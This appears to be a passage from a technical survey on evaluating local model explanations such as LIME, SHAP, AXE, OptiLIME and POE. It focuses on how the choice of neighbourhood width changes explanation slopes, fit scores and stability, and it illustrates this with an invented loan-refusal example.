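AXE, which Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) present in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, tests whether the highest-ranked features help to predict what the model does. For each case, the program does the following:

1. It takes the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
2. It finds the $k$ records in the data set that are closest to the case on those features alone.
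3. It uses the model's predictions for those records to guess its prediction for the case.

The overall score is the share of cases for which the guess is right. In one example, four methods explained why a network had classified a patient as diabetic. With the top four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on ten models built with the kind of attack described earlier, which hides a model's reliance on race or sex from LIME or SHAP. They wrote some explanations that named the protected feature and others that named a decoy. The correct explanations scored at least 0.955 on AXE, and the decoys at most 0.765. A common alternative, which changes the top feature slightly and measures how much the output changes, scored a decoy above the correct explanation for three of the ten models.

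The correct explanations in that test were informative even though they named the same feature for everyone. AXE penalises a constant list of features only if those features predict the model's output poorly, as a test of content should.

However, if the model uses income and tax paid rises in step with income, AXE scores an explanation that names tax just as highly as one that names income. The test also favours importance by removal over importance by slope. For the applicant on €60,000 in the earlier example, the correct slope is zero, but income still predicts the model's output very well. Because the neighbours need to match the case on only a few features, a high score does not show that an explanation accurately describes a small region around the case.

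### R² at different widths

Adherence scores have a similar weakness, since most programs compute them on the same neighbourhood they used to fit the surrogate. Changing the neighbourhood width changes both the surrogate's error and the variation in the model's outputs, so a higher $R^2$ at one width does not necessarily mean a smaller error.

The rippled line at $x=0$ shows how misleading the comparison can be. In the table below, the second and third columns describe each surrogate's fit in its own neighbourhood. The last two columns give its $R^2$ on fixed test neighbourhoods, where steps from the case have a standard deviation $t$ of 0.02 or 0.1.

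| Width used for fitting | R², own neighbourhood | Typical error, own neighbourhood | R², t = 0.02 | R², t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.0003 | 0.997 | −0.61 |
| s = 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.071 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| s = 1 | 0.995 | 0.071 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Widening the neighbourhood from $s=0.1$ to $s=1$ raises $R^2$ from 0.79 to 0.995, although the typical error also rises. $R^2$ increases because the line's overall climb accounts for more of the variation relative to the ripple. The narrowest and widest surrogates both have nearly perfect scores, but the narrowest has a slope of 2.96 and the widest has a slope of 1.00.

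On a fixed test neighbourhood, every surrogate is scored against the same variation in the outputs. The narrowest surrogate then predicts best for small steps but worse than a constant for larger ones.

The same problem affects the OptiLIME curves of adherence against width, because Visani and colleagues score each surrogate in the neighbourhood defined by its own width. The fall in $R^2$ reflects changes in both the error and the variation. *Green LIME* also sets the test width equal to the fitting width. This suits its purpose of comparing two ways of sampling at one width, but its errors at different widths should not be compared.

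Comparing $R^2$ across cases can also mislead. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains models of energy systems, averages LIME's $R^2$ over all its test cases. Suppose one case lies at the bottom of a smooth curve such as $x^2$. The best line there is flat, and $R^2$ is 0 at every neighbourhood width, even when the neighbourhood is so small that the line's error is negligible. That case would lower the average although its explanation is correct.

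Laugel and colleagues avoid the problem by testing every surrogate for a case on the same sphere. On a synthetic data set with two interlocking half-moons, LIME's default surrogates matched the model much better in large spheres than in small ones. A score computed on LIME's broad sample could have hidden the poor match in small spheres. Narrowing the kernel raised the average score on the fixed spheres from 0.89 to 0.96.

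Gaudel and colleagues conclude that the ordinary $R^2$ is a good guide to the width. They explained time-series models whose important segments they knew, and s-LIME found the most of those segments at the width where its $R^2$ was highest. But finding which features a model uses is easier than estimating how far a slope holds. All five surrogates in the table identify the only feature, but their estimates of its effect differ by a factor of three.

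A fixed test can still favour one explainer over another. In the table, the surrogate with $s=0.1$ scores best for steps of that size. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explainer will score best on a test that uses the neighbourhood and error measure it was fitted with. They therefore recommend avoiding tests on artificial neighbourhoods altogether. That recommendation goes too far when the user's question already fixes the range, as it does when a refused applicant is considering a particular change.

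### Adding stability and fidelity together

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine the two properties in a single Trust Score:

$$T=\alpha R+\beta F,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

The robustness $R$ is 1 minus the average difference between the explanation of a case and the explanations of slightly noisy copies of it. The fidelity $F$ is meant to show whether the highest-ranked features really affect the prediction. $R$ and $F$ each have a weight of 0.5 by default.

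Two hypothetical explainers show how much depends on the weights. Explainer A gives every applicant the same list, while explainer B adapts its list to each applicant.

| Explainer | R | F | T with α = 0.5 | T with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same list for everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B: list depends on the applicant | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

A scores higher than B once the weight on robustness exceeds about 0.57. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest a weight above 0.5 for explanations to non-technical staff, so they could be given A, the list with no information about the individual case.

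The weights do not always matter this much. In the paper's audit of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar, SHAP's robustness on a random forest was 0.90 and LIME's was 0.70. Their average fidelity was almost the same, at 0.80 for SHAP and 0.81 for LIME, so LIME would score higher overall only if fidelity had more than 93% of the weight.

The fidelity formula has a more serious problem. The program replaces the top $k$ features with their average values and calculates

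$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon},$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered case. If removing the features changes nothing, $F_k$ is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a value near 1 the other way round, as a sign that the features matter. Their numbers follow the formula, since they generally fall as the program removes more features.

The definition of fidelity affects the ranking. On the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by about 2%, and removing SHAP's changed it by about 16%. The formula gives higher fidelity to smaller changes, so LIME received a Trust Score of 0.81 against SHAP's 0.73. If fidelity is instead the average relative change in the prediction, SHAP leads by 0.47 to 0.43 at equal weights.

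For some cases in the audit, SHAP produced an empty explanation, giving every feature of a boosted-tree model a score of zero. This left the robustness formula undefined, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to every score, which turned each empty explanation into one that gave all 83 features equal importance. Any two such explanations match perfectly, and SHAP's robustness on this model was 0.978, the highest in the audit. The researchers recognise that these explanations are uninformative, but agreement between them still raises the Trust Score. Reporting stability and fidelity separately, along with the number of empty explanations, would make this problem visible.

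## Choosing a neighbourhood width for a stated purpose

Many explanations use a neighbourhood width that nobody chose for the question at hand. LIME's default depends only on the number of features, so every applicant gets the same width. Shrestha and colleagues consider it too large to be truly local. Other researchers set a small value by hand. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 random samples per case "to preserve locality". If the random noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, the effective sample size would be about 20 with one feature and about 2 with two features.

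*Green LIME* points out that it is difficult or even impossible to specify a reasonable width without knowing how much the model curves near the case. The alternative is to measure something at several widths and choose a width based on the results.

### OptiLIME's search

OptiLIME asks the user for a required level of adherence and looks for the largest width that provides it.

1. The user sets a target $R^2$, written $R^*$.
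2. The program runs LIME at a few random widths and records the $R^2$ of each surrogate.
3. It continues with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the width and uses it to pick the next width to try. This suits a score that is slow to compute and varies between runs.
4. It returns the width with the best score, and the user accepts whatever stability comes with it.

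The score is

$$\ell(\sigma)=\begin{cases}R^2(\sigma) & \text{if } R^2(\sigma)\le R^*,\\ 2R^*-R^2(\sigma) & \text{if } R^2(\sigma)>R^*.\end{cases}$$

The second line penalises a fit that is better than required. With a target of 0.9, a width with an $R^2$ of 0.97 scores 0.83, so the search moves on to wider neighbourhoods. The score is highest when $R^2$ equals the target.

This score does not include stability. Visani and colleagues assume, from their toy curves, that a wider neighbourhood is always more stable and fits less well. Subhash and colleagues also recommend maximising robustness subject to a minimum level of faithfulness, because an explanation forced to stay the same under all small changes will also stay the same under those that change the prediction.

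The assumption that fit worsens as the neighbourhood widens can fail. On the rippled line $x+0.1\sin(20x)$, with samples drawn around $x=0$, $R^2$ is 0.9 at width $s=0.064$ and again at $s=0.21$. The fitted slopes at these widths are 1.88 and 1.00, and $R^2$ cannot distinguish between them. Every width above 0.21 also meets the target of 0.9, so there is no largest width that does.

#### Two patients

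Visani and colleagues tried the method on NHANES I, an American health survey with 79 features for 14,407 people. A boosted-tree model predicted each person's risk of death over twenty years of follow-up. They explained its predictions for two people picked at random, with a target of 0.9.

The coefficient for age was 3.56 for the first patient, aged 65, and 0.79 for the second, aged 49. Sex also mattered more for the older patient. Being male added 3.04 to his predicted risk, while being female lowered the younger patient's by 1.49. Visani and colleagues read the age coefficients as the effect of one more year, but they had standardised the features before training, so the coefficients may instead describe the effect of an increase of one standard deviation.

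The younger patient's neighbourhood was narrower, probably because the model curves more there, and both stability indices were lower. The same target therefore gave the two patients explanations that cover regions of different sizes and are not equally reliable. Part of the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 could come from the difference in width, but a doctor who saw only the coefficients would not know that the widths differed.

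Each search used 40 widths and took about two minutes on a laptop. At LIME's default of 5,000 samples, 40 runs make 200,000 queries to the model. Most of these queries are avoidable because LIME's broad sample does not depend on the width. A program could draw one large sample, query the model once for each point and recompute only the weights for each width.

### Why 0.9?

Visani and colleagues call 0.9 "a reasonable level of adherence" and give no further reason. In his thesis, Visani uses 0.8 for credit customers. He also uses 0.95 there as the threshold for a good enough fit in a different method, which divides the data into regions and fits a linear model in each.

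An $R^2$ of 0.9 means that the surrogate's typical error is 32% of the spread of the model's outputs in the neighbourhood. At 0.95 it is 22%, and at 0.8 it is 45%. These percentages are relative to the spread, so they don't show whether the error is one percentage point of risk or ten.

The effect of changing the target is easiest to see on a smooth curve, $a+bu+cu^2$. With samples drawn from a normal distribution around the case, the width that gives a particular $R^2$ is

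$$s=\frac{|b|}{\sqrt2\,|c|}\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}}.$$

Lowering the target from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the neighbourhood 50% wider, and raising it to 0.95 makes it 31% narrower. The surrogate's slope stays at $b$ at every width, so widening the neighbourhood doesn't move it away from the gradient. If the curve also has a small cubic term, the difference between the surrogate's slope and the gradient grows with $s^2$, so lowering the target from 0.9 to 0.8 makes that difference about 2.25 times as large.

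Visani and colleagues compared OptiLIME with LIME's default on two credit customers, one whom the model rated a good payer and one a bad payer. The default's explanations were more stable, but they fitted the model poorly near each customer. They advise users who want more stability to lower the target $R^2$, and warn that the explanation then becomes more global. Choosing a target of 0.8 rather than 0.9 therefore gives an explanation that covers a wider region around the customer, and $R^2$ does not help the user decide how wide a region their purpose requires.

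### Finding how far an explanation reaches

A program can take a finished explanation and find how far from the case it still works, instead of setting a level of fit and finding the width. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the largest box around a case in which the explanation's error stays below a limit at every point. The program queries points inside a box to look for one where the error exceeds the limit. If it finds none, it tries a box twice as wide; otherwise, it tries a size between the last box that passed and the one that failed.

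The error is the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the model's, in the units of the output, so it is easier to relate to a decision than $R^2$. However, the main experiments allowed an error of up to 0.25. For a predicted probability, that is 25 percentage points, which is far too much for most lending decisions.

Random queries can also miss points that break the limit. If 1% of the box breaks it, 1,000 queries will almost certainly find such a point, but if only 0.1% does, they will find none 37% of the time.

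On a set of American home-loan records, LIME's explanations usually stayed valid over a wider region than SHAP's. SHAP's explanations typically matched the model exactly at the case being explained but applied less well to neighbouring cases. For one applicant, LIME's error exceeded the limit even at the case being explained, so its explanation had no valid region.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared LIME's explanations inside and outside these regions. The top five features of applicants inside the region overlapped with those of the original explanation by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.77 outside. The rank correlations were 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside. The regions separate similar explanations from less similar ones, but not sharply. Some of the disagreement inside them may come from LIME's random sampling.

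### Setting the trade-off with explicit weights

A designer can also skip the width and optimise the explanation's properties directly. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, present a method called POE that chooses the explanations $w_n$ of many cases together. In one version it minimises

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,m}S_{nm}\|w_n-w_m\|^2+\lambda_C\sum_n\|w_n\|_1.$$

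The first term penalises differences between the explanation and the model's gradient, so $\lambda_F$ is the weight on faithfulness. The second penalises differences between the explanations of similar cases, where $S_{nm}$ measures the similarity between cases $n$ and $m$. The third favours simple explanations, in which many features have a score of zero. POE can also use other definitions of these properties.

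The two slopes of opposite sign on the rippled line, 3 and −1, show how the weights work. The table treats the two cases as fully similar and leaves out the simplicity term.

| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on robustness | First slope | Second slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

#### Results against tuned methods

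Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with LIME and SmoothGrad at many widths on eight mathematical functions, including cubics, waves and exponentials. For most of the functions, only POE covered the full range of best trade-offs between faithfulness and robustness. They also tested AGG, which averages existing explanations, and MOFAE, which searches with a genetic algorithm. AGG's performance was limited by the explanations it averaged. MOFAE found many good explanations but gave the user no control over which trade-off each one represented.

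A wider neighbourhood can make SmoothGrad explanations less faithful without making them more stable. For the cubic $x^3$, the gradient is $3x^2$ and the averaged gradient is $3x^2+3s^2$, where $s$ is the neighbourhood width. Widening adds the same amount to every explanation, so faithfulness falls while the differences between explanations stay the same. For the exponential $e^x$, averaging multiplies every gradient by $e^{s^2/2}$, so widening makes the explanations both less faithful and less alike.

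POE led the other methods, but the comparison favoured it by using the scores that POE minimises. No other method could beat POE on the weighted sum of those scores. The experiments on these functions also treated every pair of cases as equally similar, however far apart. This definition of robustness puts local methods at a disadvantage, because they are not meant to give distant cases the same explanation. The experiments did not test whether people make better decisions with POE's explanations.

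#### What the weights leave open

The weights make the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose them, and a weight of 0.5 does not mean halfway. If all $N$ cases count as equally similar and there is no simplicity term, the solution moves every gradient towards the average gradient. The remaining distance from the average is

$$\frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F+2N\lambda_R}$$

times the original one. With equal weights, this is 20% for two cases but only 0.05% for a thousand. The program can avoid this by replacing the sums with averages, but the user needs to know which version it uses.

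The similarity measure matters as much as the weights. Tadesse and colleagues say it should come from knowledge of the subject and the user's task. Like a neighbourhood width, it determines which cases should share an explanation.

Matching the gradient also works only for very small changes to the input, and for a random forest this version of POE would return zeros. An explanation for a refused applicant would need a different target, such as the gradient averaged over changes of a realistic size.

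### A procedure

The procedure below combines these methods with the earlier evidence on users and scores. None of the works it draws on tests the whole procedure.

1. State the size of the change that the user cares about, in the feature's own units. This comes first, before anyone has seen an explanation.
2. Fit surrogates at several widths and test all of them on the same fresh points, spread over the stated range. Report the error in the units of the prediction, together with the error from assuming that the feature has no effect. A surrogate that does worse than that is misleading for this user.
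3. At each width, draw enough samples for repeated runs to agree on the signs and the order of the main features. Sample inside the neighbourhood where the data allow it. If an affordable sample is not enough, that width is not available.
4. Measure input stability only among similar cases that the model treats alike. Subhash and colleagues draw a similar line when they restrict their general measures of sensitivity to changes that leave the model's output stable. Equal outputs are not quite enough, though, because the model may respond differently to the change that the user has in mind. The comparison should include only cases in which that change has a similar effect.
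5. Plot the coefficients, the errors and both kinds of stability against the width.
6. Among the widths that are stable enough, choose the one with the smallest error over the stated range. Tell the user what that range is, and give a warning if a main feature changes sign or rank at another plausible width.

Here, unlike in OptiLIME, stability is a requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. Once repeated runs and comparable cases agree well enough for the user's purpose, extra stability does not justify a larger error.

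Sometimes no width will pass. The designer can then show the curve itself, or the model's predictions for a few specific changes, instead of reducing the model's behaviour to one slope.

### One refusal, two widths

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Alice asks for €10,000 and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 20%. Let $u$ be the size of the loan in thousands of euros above €10,000. With everything else in her record fixed, the model's predicted risk in per cent is

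$$r(u)=22.75+2u-1.5\,\Phi(u/0.2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The risk increases by 2 percentage points for every extra €1,000, except for a drop of 1.5 points around €10,000. The drop might come from a special offer in the training data that started at that amount. Alice's predicted risk is 22%.

Alice wants to know whether borrowing up to €2,000 less would help. A developer at the lender wants to know why some slightly larger loans get a lower predicted risk, and is interested in changes of up to €100.

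The table gives the slope in percentage points per €1,000 for Alice and for a second applicant, who asks for €10,500 but otherwise has the same record. The last two columns give the typical error, in percentage points, from using Alice's slope to predict the effect of steps spread evenly over each range.

| Width | Slope at €10,000 | Slope at €10,500 | Error, steps up to €100 | Error, steps up to €2,000 |
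|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | −0.90 | 1.85 | 0.002 | 2.72 |
| €100 | −0.68 | 1.78 | 0.014 | 2.46 |
| €200 | −0.12 | 1.56 | 0.046 | 1.82 |
| €500 | 0.89 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| €1,000 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| €2,000 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| €4,000 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

With 1,000 samples drawn inside the neighbourhood, the slope varies between runs by about 0.03 or less at every width in the table, which is small enough not to be a problem here.

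For Alice, the error is smallest at a width of €1,000. At widths of €200 and below, the slope is negative, which suggests that borrowing less would raise her risk. The error at these widths is also larger than the 1.69 points she would get by assuming that loan size has no effect.

The second applicant is a fair comparison for her, because the model rejects both now and would accept both if they borrowed €2,000 less. Their slopes are 1.41 and 1.48 at a width of €1,000, but at €100 they would get opposite advice.

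The lender could therefore tell Alice that each €1,000 less would lower her predicted risk by about 1.4 percentage points, and that this is usually accurate to about 0.3 points for reductions of up to €2,000. For a loan of €8,000, the slope predicts a risk of 19.2% and the model predicts 18.75%, so she would be accepted either way. If Alice already has €8,000 in mind, the lender should run the model at that amount, since the slope can only approximate the model's prediction. The slope is useful for comparing amounts or features.

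The developer needs a width of €50 or €100. At these widths the slope is negative, which is correct for small changes and indicates the drop. At a width of €1,000, the slope hides the drop, and its error of 0.13 points is more than twice the 0.05-point error from assuming no effect.

Comparing Alice with the second applicant is not a fair test of stability for the developer. An extra €100 lowers Alice's predicted risk by 0.09 points but raises the other applicant's by 0.19. The model responds differently to the two, so their explanations should differ too. A fairer comparison is with an applicant who asks for €10,020. At a width of €100, that applicant's slope is −0.67, almost the same as Alice's.

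Plotting the slope against the width would show the slope crossing zero at about €220. Both users should see this plot. Alice would learn that a reduction of only €100 would not help her, and the developer would learn that the odd behaviour is confined to a small range.

A real application has many features, so the designer needs a sensible step for each one, such as a year of age or €1,000 of income. The neighbourhood can then have a different width for each feature.

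### Picking the width for its answer

In the example, a lender free to choose the width could report either that a larger loan counts in Alice's favour or that it counts against her, and each statement would describe the model correctly at some width. Similar choices are possible with real data. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the width, 20% of LIME's coefficients changed sign. The halved width was not extreme, because they had set the original by a common rule, the median distance between records. They conclude that the choice of width has no definite answer when the true importance of the features is unknown.

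*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, the provider can pick whichever plausible explanation suits it, because there is no objective reason to prefer one explanation method over another. Judges and regulators then have a hard time deciding whether the explanation is acceptable.

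This argument goes too far when the recipient's question is fixed. For reductions of up to €2,000, the error is 2.46 points at a width of €100 and 0.29 at €1,000, which is an objective reason to prefer the wider neighbourhood. The argument still has force when the lender may choose the question, because it can choose the answer by choosing the question. The question should therefore come from the applicant or a regulator.

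To avoid choosing the width case by case, the lender could also fix and publish in advance the rule that produces it, including the step for each feature, the largest acceptable error and the test points. This is better than fixing one width for all applicants, which would suit some of them badly, as OptiLIME's two patients show.

The rule has to be specific. A promise that every explanation will have an $R^2$ of 0.9 in its own neighbourhood would not protect Alice, because two widths meet that target exactly. The slope is −0.67 at about €100 and 1.24 at about €760. The lender would also have to fix the sampling method, the distance measure, any ridge penalty and the random seed, since each can change the result.

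Reporting the results at other widths makes a convenient choice of width easier to notice. Knab and colleagues describe ExpLIMEable, an interactive dashboard that lets the person receiving an explanation change its parameters. Most applicants would not know which setting to use, so a short warning that the sign depends on the size of the change would probably help them more. An auditor could use the full plot.

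Neither measure fully solves the problem. A lender can try many rules on past applicants and publish the one whose explanations suit it best. The lender also still chooses the model and the data behind it. An outsider can check the published width only by querying the same model, so disclosure protects applicants only if an auditor can query it.
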